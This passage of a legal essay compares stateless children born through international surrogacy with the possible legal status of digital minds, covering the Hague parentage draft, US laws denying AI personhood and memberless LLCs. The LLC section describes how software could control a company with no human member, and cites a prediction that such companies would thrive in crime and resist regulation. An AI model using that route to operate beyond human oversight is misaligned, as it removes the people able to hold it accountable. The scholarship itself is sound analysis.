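If the order came into force, some children would be stateless and others would be citizens who could not prove it. Mondaq's *Birthright Citizenship* (2026), a law firm's alert, distinguishes whether a child acquires citizenship at birth from whether a federal agency will issue or accept a document that recognises it. Trump's order concerns documents. A president cannot repeal citizenship that the Constitution grants, so as long as *Barbara* covers these children, they are American even if they are refused passports. A court that later ordered the passports to be issued would be confirming a status the children had held since birth.

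Such a child would be better off than the Balaz twins in one respect, because she would have a good legal claim against a particular government. At first, though, the claim might make little difference to her. She could not fly home, and officials might treat her as removable, though it is unclear where they could send a baby no other country considered its citizen. Under UNHCR's handbook on stateless persons, whether someone is stateless depends on officials' practice as well as the written law, so a long and consistent refusal to recognize her citizenship could make her stateless under the 1954 Convention even though the Constitution made her American.

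The situation would be worse if the Supreme Court accepted paid surrogacy as an exception to birthplace citizenship. The children would then have no American citizenship, and their nationality would depend on the intended parents' country. Many would still get a nationality. A Chinese client's child is generally Chinese by descent if Chinese officials accept the client as the parent, so Chinese clients, whom American politicians complain about most, would seldom have stateless children. German courts have accepted Californian judgments since 2014 when one intended parent is a genetic parent, and those children should get German nationality.

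If a married American surrogate bore a child for a British couple, the child could be stateless at birth for the same reason as X and Y. Britain would regard the surrogate and her spouse as the parents, while the American agencies would regard the British couple as the parents. The British couple could usually fix this by registering the child as British, which costs just over £1,000 and can take several months, according to Mondaq. The lawyers had heard talk of a faster procedure if the United States stopped issuing passports to these children.

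Children whose parents' countries took longer would be stateless for longer. If the exception had existed in 2000, the Mennesson twins would have had no nationality for well over a decade, since they still hadn't obtained French nationality when the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2014. Aki Mukai's twins, whom Japan refused to register, would also have had no nationality.

The order has no exemption for a child who would otherwise be stateless. A government that objects to foreigners buying their children a second nationality could deny its own only to children who already have another. The 1961 Convention permits this, but the American Constitution does not, on the majority's reading in *Barbara*. A country that finds the American rule too generous could still adopt this narrower one without leaving any child stateless.

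### A treaty about judgments

Countries could also deal with the disagreement over parentage itself. The Hague Conference has worked on the problem since 2010. A group of experts met twelve times between 2016 and 2022 and proposed two instruments, one for parentage in general and another for international surrogacy. The Conference's governing council asked for a single text instead, because it worried about treating children differently according to how they were born. A working group then met five times between 2023 and 2025. Its 25 members included Germany, India, Japan, Ukraine, Britain and the United States.

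The draft it published in November 2025 would make a judgment on parentage from one member country valid in the others without a separate court case. The judgment must be final and bind everyone, including people who were not parties to the case. It must also come from a country that has one of the listed links with the case, a requirement the drafters framed partly as a precaution against the sale and trafficking of children. In a surrogacy case, the surrogate and the intended parents must have given free and informed consent before conception.

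The draft does not cover birth certificates. Most people never go to court about their parentage, which arises automatically at birth or when a father acknowledges a child. The HCCH working group could not agree on rules for the documents that record parentage, and offered only an optional form that would help foreign officials understand them. The group argued that judgments deserve more trust because a judge has examined the case and somebody could have appealed, and that complicated cases often end in a judgment.

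In Californian surrogacy, a court usually declares the intended parents to be the parents, whereas in Ukraine they simply get a birth certificate. This makes the draft a poor fit for statelessness. It covers American children with a Californian judgment, but they already have a nationality. X and Y had neither a nationality nor a judgment to present. A treaty might persuade Ukraine to start issuing judgments, and some members of the working group worried that it would send more families to court.

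Even a judgment that meets all the conditions might not be accepted, because a country would have several ways out:

- **Refusal in a particular case.** An authority could refuse a judgment because of the surrogate's age, a lack of proper consent, trafficking, or harsh terms in her contract. It could also object that someone had moved her to another country for the birth, as agencies did in Nepal.
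- **Declarations.** A country could announce in advance that it will accept only certain surrogacy judgments, such as those where an intended parent is a genetic parent, where nobody made an improper profit, where the surrogate agreed again after the birth, or where the country of birth regulates surrogacy.
- **A surrogacy reservation.** A country could join the treaty and still refuse all judgments that follow a surrogacy.
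- **Choice of partners.** A country could decide which other members it will apply the treaty with.

Countries could still be more generous under their own law. The draft also left them free to ban surrogacy at home, and it did not cover the rights that follow from parentage, which presumably include nationality. The treaty would then have helped a stateless child only indirectly, if a country that had to recognise her parents also gave nationality to its citizens' children.

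### Why the negotiators could not agree

Nearly everyone in the working group wanted common rules on recognition. They disagreed about how many conditions to attach to them.

Some members wanted the conditions spelled out in detail. They argued that courts now refuse to recognize foreign parentage under a vague public policy exception, and that a list would tell couples the requirements beforehand. It might also improve how clinics treat surrogates, since other countries would not recognize a judgment from a surrogacy that broke the rules. They denied that this amounted to regulating surrogacy, because the conditions would apply only when someone asked for recognition.

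Other members wanted fewer conditions and more reliance on the choice of partner countries. If a country had already examined another's legal system and decided to trust it, they saw no reason for a registry clerk to recheck the surrogate's consent years later. They also thought that refusing recognition penalises a child for what adults did before she was born. Several countries already recognise foreign parentage more readily than the draft would require, so they doubted that the draft would add much.

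I find the second group more convincing about the child and the first more convincing about the surrogate.

The conditions cannot help a woman who has already signed an unfair contract, but they might change later contracts. A child who does not meet the conditions gains nothing from any changes clinics make afterwards.

One member government rejected the whole approach. It said even safeguards could be read as legitimising surrogacy, which it called intolerable, and it wanted no mention of surrogacy in the text. It protects these children case by case, for instance in adoption cases, by asking whether the relationship that has formed is in the child's interests.

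The reservation was supposed to satisfy such governments by letting them refuse every surrogacy judgment. But they fear what a treaty would imply, and a reservation doesn't change what it implies. Detailed safeguards may even strengthen the implication, because a surrogacy that met an international list of conditions would look officially approved. The French government's objection that recognition rewards evasion also applies to a treaty, although many countries that don't allow surrogacy at home already recognise some of its results and have kept their bans.

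The reservation also created a problem for the treaty's supporters. Surrogacy was one of the main reasons for having a treaty, but the countries most likely to refuse recognition were also the most likely to use the reservation or stay out. Those countries would not join unless they could opt out, yet letting them do so meant that a family could not tell from the treaty alone whether a particular country would accept their judgment, even though the treaty's purpose was to make recognition predictable.

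The working group could not agree whether to move to a Special Commission, the stage at which governments would negotiate the text. The council met in early March 2026 and, according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), decided not to move to one "at this stage". It asked the organisation's staff to follow developments and report before its 2028 meeting. After sixteen years, the project is dormant but not formally abandoned.

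### The European Union's proposal

In December 2022 the European Commission proposed a more ambitious measure for a smaller group of countries. Under its proposed regulation, parentage established in one EU member state would hold in all the others, including for children born through surrogacy. Unlike the Hague draft, the regulation covered official documents as well as judgments. It would also have created a European Certificate of Parenthood that families could show to any authority. A court could still invoke public policy, but not in a way that discriminated against the child.

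The proposal would not have required EU countries to accept parentage established in California or Ukraine. But when a court in the EU decided parentage for itself, it would normally have had to apply the law of the country where the woman giving birth habitually lives. For a child born to a Ukrainian surrogate, the court would apply Ukrainian law and so recognize the intended parents, unless it objected on public policy grounds.

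Family law measures need the unanimous agreement of the member states taking part. The European Parliament, which has only a consultative role here, backed the proposal in December 2023, but Italy's Senate had already objected to it. It was still only a proposal in November 2025, when the HCCH working group recorded a concern about how it would fit with a Hague treaty. Unanimity looks unlikely while Italy prosecutes its citizens for surrogacy abroad. A group of at least nine countries could go ahead without the rest, as some have done with divorce law, but the countries that refuse recognition would presumably not join.

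### What the safeguards would have done for Manji and the twins

The Hague draft would not have helped Manji. India's Supreme Court never ruled on who her parents were, so her only proof of parentage was a birth certificate, which the draft does not cover.

The Balaz twins had a judgment from the Gujarat High Court, but the draft requires a final judgment, and the government's appeal was still pending. Even a final judgment would have changed nothing in Germany, because Germany already agreed that the surrogate was their mother.

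A treaty could have made a difference if Indian courts had worked like Californian ones and declared the German couple the twins' parents and Ikufumi Yamada Manji's father. India would then have had no reason to treat the children as its own, and they would have needed Germany and Japan to accept the judgments. Both countries could have refused. Given the Mukai ruling and the German ambassador's remarks about human dignity, both would probably have made the surrogacy reservation. They could also have declined to take India as a partner, or accepted only partners that regulated surrogacy, which India did not. The fathers' genetic link to the children would have met one of the draft's possible conditions, but a general reservation would still have applied.

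Birthplace citizenship would have prevented the children's statelessness without any action by Germany or Japan. Until July 1987, India granted it to almost everyone born there, whatever their parents' nationality. Under that rule, Manji and the twins would have been Indian from birth, and officials could have given them passports without identifying their mothers. The children would still have needed visas to go home with their fathers.

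## Birthplace, parent and nationality applied to a digital mind

India's old birthplace rule would have made Manji and the Balaz twins citizens, because nobody doubted that they were born in Anand. A digital mind has no obvious birthplace, and several firms may have a claim to be its parent. Even if its birthplace and parent were clear, it would not be a national of any country, because legislators wrote nationality law for human beings.

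### Four possible birthplaces

Suppose a firm trains a model in a data centre in Norway. Training produces a very large file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The firm sends a copy to a partner in Singapore. When a customer in Germany asks for a session, the partner uses the weights to start an instance of the mind on servers in Canada and Brazil, which each do part of the computing. Engineers usually keep an instance's machines close together because the machines have to exchange data constantly, but splitting them between countries is possible. Sending one reply in a conversation to a Canadian data centre and the next to a Brazilian one would raise the same difficulty of assigning the instance to one country.

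Norway has a good claim to be the mind's birthplace because it was trained there, and training leaves contracts, power bills and other records that are hard to fake later. But if the place of training counts as the birthplace, every instance has the same one, including an instance that a stranger starts ten years later on another continent. Firms also often train a model further somewhere else.

Singapore's claim to be the birthplace is weak. Stored weights are more like a frozen embryo than a child, and nobody treats the country where an embryo is stored as the child's birthplace. Copies of the weights could also be in fifty countries at once.

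Starting an instance is the closest thing to a birth, which favours Canada and Brazil as the birthplace. Both grant citizenship by birthplace, but a child cannot be born partly in both. Training also involves running the model, so if the system can have experiences at all, they may have begun earlier, in Norway.

Germany's only connection to the model is the customer. That is a good reason to apply German consumer law, and the EU's AI Act already covers some foreign firms because people use their systems' output in the EU. But this protects the customer rather than the model, and a popular model has customers nearly everywhere, so their location is a poor basis for giving it a nationality.

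Norway looks like the right choice if the mind is the model, and Canada or Brazil if it is a single running instance, but nobody has settled which it is. The choice also depends on what the connecting factor is for. The country with the servers can send an inspector to the building, while Norway can set conditions before training begins. Neither is a good counterpart to the birth country in the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, which has to provide a nationality if no other country does. An operator can move an instance to another country in seconds, and Norway would be unlikely to accept responsibility for every copy that anyone ever runs.

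Legislators could use a legal fiction to settle where a digital mind was born. The 1961 Convention already does this for babies born at sea, treating them as born in the country whose flag the ship flies. A country could likewise treat an instance as born wherever its operator registered it. But shipowners often choose their flags for the lightest regulation, and operators could choose where to register instances for the same reason.

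### Who could count as the parent

A legal parent has a duty to care for a child, makes decisions for her and often passes on a nationality. In the example, the candidates for the digital mind's parent are the Norwegian developer, the Singaporean firm that runs the instance, the owners of the Canadian and Brazilian servers, and the German customer.

The developer, server owner and customer behind a digital mind are a poor match for the egg donor, surrogate and intended mother in a gestational surrogacy. An egg donor supplies half the genes of one child, while a developer supplies the weights for any number of instances. A surrogate knows she is pregnant, but a company that rents out servers may not know what its clients run on them. Intended parents plan to raise the child, whereas the customer may want the digital mind for only a few hours of work.

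A more useful question is who could do a parent's job. The developer knows the model best, but if it has published the weights, it can't control what other people do with them. The server owner can do little except cut the power. The customer sets the tasks but may not know that a mind is involved. The operator controls the instructions, the tools, the length of the session and whether anyone saves a record from which the instance could resume. Its logs also record that it started the instance.

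If legislators wanted a default as simple as the rule that the birth mother is the mother, they could reasonably name the operator as the mind's creator, meaning the person or firm that causes it to be instantiated. The developer could be the backup if the operator went out of business. Countries would have to agree on the same default. If Norwegian law named the operator and Singaporean law named the developer, each firm could say the other was responsible, much as British and Ukrainian law each assigned the twins X and Y to the other country's couple.

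The operator also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the mind's work and may save money by neglecting it. Family courts can take a child from bad parents because the parents don't own her. Legislators have mostly considered a firm's responsibility to the people its AI harms, rather than to the AI itself. For example, a proposed Ohio law, House Bill 469, would hold the human owners or developers responsible for harm an AI causes, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

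### Why statelessness is the wrong first description

The mind would not be stateless under the 1954 Convention, even though none of the five countries in the example would consider it a national, because the Convention's definition covers only persons and the mind would not qualify as one.

Manji had no nationality, but she was legally a person in both India and Japan. Killing her would have been murder, nobody could lawfully sell her, and a court could order whoever held her to produce her. A digital mind may have no legal personhood in any country and be treated as property in all of them. "Property" is a simplification, since firms also protect models through copyright, trade secrecy and contracts. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that American law has not settled whether AI is a product, a service or something else. An AI has no rights of its own under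 any of those labels.

Nationality would be of little use to a digital mind that its owner may lawfully delete, even if a legislature got around the Gujarat High Court's reading of "person" as a natural person and "born" as delivered from a mother's body. Ships also have a nationality, and lawyers speak of stateless vessels, but a ship's nationality determines which country regulates it and does not exist for the ship's benefit.

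It helps to separate four ideas:

- Moral status means mattering for one's own sake. A legislature can ignore it but can't create or abolish it.
- Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. A company has it without having feelings, while a dog has feelings without being a legal person.
- Nationality is a legal bond with a particular state. Manji lacked one, although she had moral status and was a legal person.
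- A guardian has the authority and the duty to act for someone who cannot act alone. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and two people speak for it, one nominated by the government and one by Māori tribes with interests in the river.

Legal scholars disagree about what legal personhood is. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes an orthodox theory, on which anything that holds legal rights or duties is a person, and a bundle theory, on which personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties. The bundle theory suits digital minds better, because a legislature might want to give them only some of these rights and duties. A report to the European Parliament, quoted in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019), suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. That proposal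 was mainly about duties, so it could have made a robot a legal person without protecting it from anything.

A law can also protect a digital mind without making it a person, as laws against animal cruelty protect animals by restraining their owners. A country could forbid operators to run a mind in conditions likely to make it suffer, and appoint inspectors to check. Applying such a law would not require deciding where the mind was born.

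If someone brought a digital mind into a stricter country, the first dispute would probably be about ownership rather than parentage. English judges faced a similar question in *Somerset v Stewart* (1772). Charles Stewart had bought James Somerset in Virginia and brought him to England, then tried to ship him to Jamaica for sale. Lord Mansfield ordered Somerset's release because English law did not let a master send a slave abroad to be sold. A court in the receiving country can therefore refuse to enforce a kind of ownership that another country allows. The comparison extends only to this legal point, because Somerset was plainly a person and nobody knows whether any AI has experiences.

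### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have decided in advance that AI is not a person. AI Frontiers counted bills to exclude AI from personhood in twelve states since 2022, and four of the bills had become law by September 2026.

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720, signed 31 March 2022, in force 1 July 2022 (Idaho Code § 5-346) | Says AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" |
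| North Dakota | House Bill 1361, April 2023 (Century Code § 1-01-49) | Gives a general definition of "person" for reading state statutes |
| Utah | House Bill 249, signed 20 March 2024 (Utah Code § 63G-32-102) | Forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, land and much else |
| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837, Public Chapter 781, April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state code |

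The four laws are more accurately counted as two bans and two definitions. AI Frontiers calls them all bans, and Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) used the same word for North Dakota's. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators replaced the prohibition in their bill with a definition. Tennessee's law is a definition too. An earlier version also limited "natural person" to living members of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate cut the bill to a single clarification, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The votes listed by FastDemocracy include 26 to 6 and 93 to 2 in favour. Courts use a definition of this kind to read the existing code, and legislators can use a different one in their next statute.

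Utah's law matters most for a mind that arrives from abroad, because it bars recognition of legal personhood. If Norway made digital minds legal persons, a lawyer in Idaho could at least argue that treating one as a person there would grant nothing new. A Utah judge could not recognise its status, so the mind would have a limping personhood, valid in Norway but void in Utah. The statute is in effect a public policy exception that legislators wrote before anyone had a foreign status to present.

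The sponsor of Idaho's law, Tammy Nichols, worried that legal status could be imported from abroad. She told a committee that another country had granted an orangutan personhood, and that the animal had come to Florida under an agreement that it would keep that status. Liebman says the laws' supporters relied on apocryphal examples. A judge in Buenos Aires did call an orangutan named Sandra a non-human person in 2015, and she moved to a Florida sanctuary in 2019. But a private agreement could not have made her a person under American law, and American courts have consistently rejected animal personhood.

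The laws have changed little so far, because AI had no legal rights in these states anyway. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is likely to be on judges, who might otherwise have developed some form of AI personhood case by case. Legislators can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in saying that every one of them closes the question permanently. An animal-rights group challenged Utah's law in January 2025, but a trial judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was valid.

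Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state was not among the four that had enacted laws as of September. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop them from marrying, owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the committee considering it. He said in November that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December to act.

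### Sophia

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by a Hong Kong company. Liebman reports that the government has never released a document to support the claim, and thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Critics noted at the time that Saudi women needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their civil rights, and that migrant workers lacked full citizenship.

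No one has shown that the announcement had any legal effect, such as giving Sophia a right to own property, to sue or to object to being switched off. Even a genuine decree might have had little force abroad. Under a 1930 Hague convention, each state decides who its nationals are, but other states have to accept the decision only if it is consistent with international custom and the generally recognised principles of nationality law, which concern people.

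### A company with no people in it

A digital mind might not need to become a legal person if it could control one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American company law already allows this. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC can own property, make contracts and sue. Its owners, called members, have great freedom to decide in an operating agreement how it will be run. His method has four steps:

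1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a piece of software directs.
3. She transfers the software, and whatever money and equipment it needs, to the company.
4. She withdraws, and under the agreement the company continues with no members.

The software never acquires a legal status of its own. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. The company signs the contracts, and the agreement ties the company's decisions to the software's output. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) makes clear that the software does not have to be intelligent. In principle a thermostat could control a company this way, so a court could not tell from the software's having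 a company whether the software had a mind.

The withdrawal is the weakest step. Under many LLC statutes, a company dissolves after a set period without members (ninety days in one widely used model law). Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override that rule, and that two companies could own each other if it can't. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected the argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

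Others have predicted that judges would block the scheme because it is too far outside legal experience, because they would fear a robot takeover, or because law exists to promote human rights. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies to all three objections. Other scholars of AI and law, in an article carried by Technical.ly, agree with his basic point that several states' LLC laws do not require human oversight. But judges consider a ruling's consequences as well as a statute's wording, and one who disliked the result could find that the company had dissolved when its last member left. No reported decision seems to have tested the scheme.

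The state laws on AI personhood leave this route largely open. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the legal status of companies, and according to AI Frontiers, the exclusion laws do not address whether a non-person may run one. Tennessee's sponsors complained about AI chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but the law that passed only defines the word "person". It might keep software out of an office that a statute reserves for a "person", but Bayern's method doesn't need the software to hold any office.

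### Why competition would protect such companies

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's legal argument and was alarmed by it. He expected companies under software control to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled companies would be greatest. He also thought governments would find it almost impossible to get rid of them, because jurisdictions compete to register companies.

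States and small countries earn fees by registering companies, so they have a reason to offer permissive rules. A company can register in one place, do business in another, and usually move its registration quickly if the rules change. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not easily identify the ones without people. A state that banned companies without people would lose the fees, and the companies would carry on under another state's law. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern says such companies would be very hard to prevent because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up.

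This argument gives better reason to think the companies would continue to exist than to think they could do much. In many countries, banks have to identify the people who own or control a corporate customer. A company with no such person would have to lie, hire a front man or manage without a bank, perhaps by using cryptocurrency. A country with a large market could also require every company that trades there to have a responsible human, wherever the company is registered.

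### Whether other countries would have to accept the company

Within the United States, the law of the state where a company was formed normally governs its internal affairs, including who its members are. An Ohio court would therefore usually apply another state's law to decide whether a company formed there was valid and who its members were. Ohio could still require the company to register before doing local business and to obey the same laws as everyone else.

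A Utah judge would have a harder choice. She could treat the company as an ordinary foreign LLC that uses software, or decide that accepting it would recognise legal personhood in AI. The first reading fits the statute better, because the company would hold the rights.

Countries differ in how they treat companies formed abroad. In *Überseering* (2002), the European Court of Justice held that Germany had to recognise the legal capacity of a Dutch company that had moved its management to Germany. That duty covers companies formed under the law of an EU country. Under a 1954 treaty, Germany and the United States also recognise each other's companies. Where no such rule applies, some countries apply the law of a company's real seat, the place from which it is actually managed.

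If software on Canadian and Brazilian servers manages the company, its real seat is as hard to find as the mind's birthplace. If the applicable law requires at least one member, the company may not exist under that law. A court could also refuse to recognize the company on public policy grounds. Many places would probably accept a memberless company, but no general rule obliges all of them to.

A country that did accept the company would protect the company's property, which would include the mind. In the scheme Häusermann describes in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, the LLC owns the autonomous system that runs it. If a thief copied the weights and mistreated the copy, the company could sue over the theft, but not over the copy's suffering. If the company couldn't pay its debts, a court could have the weights sold, and the buyer could run them in any lawful way.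 Unlike a guardian, the company has no duty to consider the mind's interests.

A mind that really controlled its company could still rent its own servers, turn down unpleasant work and hire a lawyer. But it would have that control only if the founder had written the agreement that way. Other instances of the same model would get nothing from the arrangement, and the company could lawfully own some of them and hire them out.

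## Does the surrogacy record predict what creators of digital minds will do?

One country may let a company own a digital mind outright, while another holds the company responsible for how it treats the mind. A company that can choose between them has a reason to prefer the first, much as German couples had a reason to prefer Anand. No firm is known to have made a digital mind abroad to escape the law at home, and nobody seems to have compared that prospect with surrogacy in any detail. Any prediction from the surrogacy record is therefore an inference that depends on how alike the two cases are.

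### The argument and what it assumes

The comparison suggests the following argument:

1. Countries will differ on whether and how people may create digital minds.
2. Creators can choose the country in which they create them.
3. People can move what they create to another country, or use it from there.
4. The receiving countries will not have agreed on its legal status.
5. So some digital minds will arrive with a status that is disputed or absent.

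The argument assumes that people will create digital minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes them as still largely hypothetical.

The argument also infers that some creators will do this because they can. Surrogacy clients had a strong motive to go abroad, because they wanted a child and often couldn't lawfully have one at home. A firm would also need a motive, such as avoiding the cost of treating a mind well. But the conclusion doesn't depend on evasion. If a firm made a mind in Norway because electricity was cheap there and sold its services to Germans because they could pay, the mind's status in Germany would be just as unsettled.

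### Different laws, and a choice between them

Countries disagree about surrogacy, but hardly any has a rule on digital minds, so they can't yet disagree much about them. The laws in Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood but don't restrict what people create. Caviola and Saad wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no government had a plan for the emergence of digital minds. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), international frameworks treat AI systems as objects under human control and offer no criteria for addressing their possible moral status.

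India made its surrogacy rules after cases like Manji's exposed a gap in the law, and other countries chose different rules. The same could happen with digital minds, since governments already differ in how they govern AI in general. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares official definitions of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The European Union, Australia and South Korea have legally binding definitions, while Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have only non-binding ones. The study sorts the definitions by six features, such as a model's scale and the variety of its tasks, but none concerns whether a system can feel anything.

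Some countries may also be readier than others to take the possibility seriously. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how well prepared they were for sentient AI. Britain came first with only 49 points out of 100, partly because a 2022 law set up a committee that examines how government policy affects animals. Rost used language models to help with the scoring, so small gaps between countries mean little. Still, a government that already has to consider the welfare of animals such as crabs may find it easier than most to consider the welfare of software.

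The second premise has some support among people who write about AI. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, a blog essay, distinguishes preventive rules, which aim to stop people creating digital minds, from protective rules, which aim to stop people mistreating them. Either kind could cost developers money, and the essay warns that a country acting alone may just drive them to create digital minds elsewhere. It can offer no evidence of this because there are no digital minds to study, but surrogacy provides some. When India's 2012 visa rules excluded gay men but not married couples, gay men went to other countries while married couples kept coming to India.

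In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that AI firms will imitate the offshore finance industry. In his example, a holding company in Bermuda runs an Irish firm's algorithm in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. He expects software to be even harder to regulate than cargo ships, which are large and easy to track, but whose owners still avoid costly rules by registering them under foreign flags. Nussbaum is concerned with AI that harms people, and he too is arguing from analogy.

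AI companies make similar predictions, but they have an interest in doing so, and a company that threatens to leave if a rule passes may only be bargaining. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises such claims, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight.

A creator of digital minds may also have less choice of country than it claims. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI workers can move between data centres more easily than human staff can move between cities, so firms that rely on them will have more countries to choose from. But those firms still have headquarters, managers and shareholders in particular countries, and they need to do business in the large markets.

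### A model trained abroad and used in Britain

A British copyright case shows what can happen when a firm trains a model in one country and people use it in another. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures during training, but argued that none of the copying took place in Britain. Its witnesses testified that all the training ran on cloud servers abroad, and Getty dropped that part of its claim. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train their models abroad, beyond the reach of British copyright law.

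According to Mondaq, Stability's limited record-keeping made it hard to determine what had happened where. Legislators who want to treat the place of training as a digital mind's birthplace could face the same difficulty.

Getty also argued that the weights were an infringing copy, which Stability had imported by letting people in Britain download them. The High Court rejected this in November 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the weights did not store any of the pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

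The case supports the third premise, at least for ordinary software. Stability made its model abroad, under whatever rules applied there, and people in Britain used it. The case is weaker evidence for the second premise, because a firm can use foreign servers without meaning to avoid British law. The High Court examined the weights that had reached Britain and never ruled on how Stability had made them. English judges in surrogacy cases have likewise concentrated on the child in front of them, even when they disliked how the parents had obtained her.

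### Disputed status and absent status

For the fourth premise to hold, the countries involved would first have to agree whose law applied. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several connecting factors for an AI system, including where its servers are and where the people it affects are, and leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. The paper is about which country's law an AI should obey, but a court deciding which country's law protects the AI would have to consider much the same factors.

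Governments could not agree on a common rule for babies born through surrogacy after sixteen years of work at the Hague, so quick agreement on digital minds seems unlikely. Countries could still agree by accident, because they have nothing to dispute if none of them gives a digital mind any status. Digital minds will probably start in Manji's position, where the rules are missing. A direct conflict, like the one between Britain and Ukraine over X and Y, can arise only once some country gives digital minds a status that another denies.

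### Chips, customers and common standards

A surrogacy agency could open in Kathmandu within months of a crackdown in Bangkok, because it needed little more than a clinic and women willing to bear the children. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes a huge number of advanced chips, and a few countries have most of them. Caviola and Saad asked their specialists where digital minds would come from ten years after the first one was created. The median answers were 40% from the United States, 30% from China and 10% from Europe. Some participants also mentioned countries with cheaper energy or labour, as well as the oceans and outer space, where creators might face fewer restrictions.

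Those figures refer to where a system first qualifies as a digital mind. Participants pointed out that copying might later become the main way to produce more digital minds, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original. Training may also become easier to spread out, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes advances that could reduce developers' need for large data centres. For now, the concentration of chips makes creating a new kind of mind harder to move than running existing ones.

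Countries with large markets have a power over AI firms that receiving countries lacked in surrogacy. Germany's refusal to give the Balaz twins passports hurt the twins, whereas a country that refuses to let a firm sell an AI service mostly hurts the firm. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that the EU already uses this power in its AI Act. California's AI laws depend on where the users are, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), and one of them covers systems that are publicly accessible in California and have over a million monthly users.

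These laws protect customers, but a country could also set conditions on how a firm treats the mind. The EU has done something similar for animals. Since 2013 it has banned the sale of new cosmetics tested on animals, even if the tests were done abroad. Checking what happens in a foreign data centre would be difficult. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, which would report any crime it found and then discard its memories of everything else. That might ease a firm's worries about its secrets, but the firm or its host government would still have to let the inspector in, and a small country would have little to offer in return.

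The most direct way to prevent displacement would be for every important country to adopt the same standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The paper concerns AI that could threaten humanity, but its estimates suggest how long a national ban on making advanced digital minds might hold. According to the paper, a global agreement is more promising because the two countries could persuade nearly all the others to join. In surrogacy, no two countries had that much influence. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that coordination will become harder if AI development spreads to more places.

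Bostrom and Shulman also prefer joint action. They think it would be undesirable for the most ethically concerned countries or companies to bind themselves so tightly that they fell behind. But joint action requires some agreement on the purpose of a shared standard. Like the governments at The Hague, negotiators on digital minds would disagree about whether to set safeguards for something that some of them want banned. They would also disagree about whether there is anyone to protect, and some governments would see no point in a welfare treaty for software.

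An agreement about dangerous AI might succeed first, because governments can fear for their citizens without believing in machine consciousness. It could also prevent some digital minds from being created, as a side effect. But participants in Caviola and Saad's survey worried that early rules dominated by concern for human safety would neglect digital minds in ways that were hard to reverse.

### Nobody to bring the case

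Ikufumi Yamada, Jan Balaz and the Mennessons all fought to take on the legal duties of a parent. A creator who earns money from a digital mind may prefer not to have such duties. If the law treats the mind as a product, the creator can copy it, sell it and switch it off without asking anyone.

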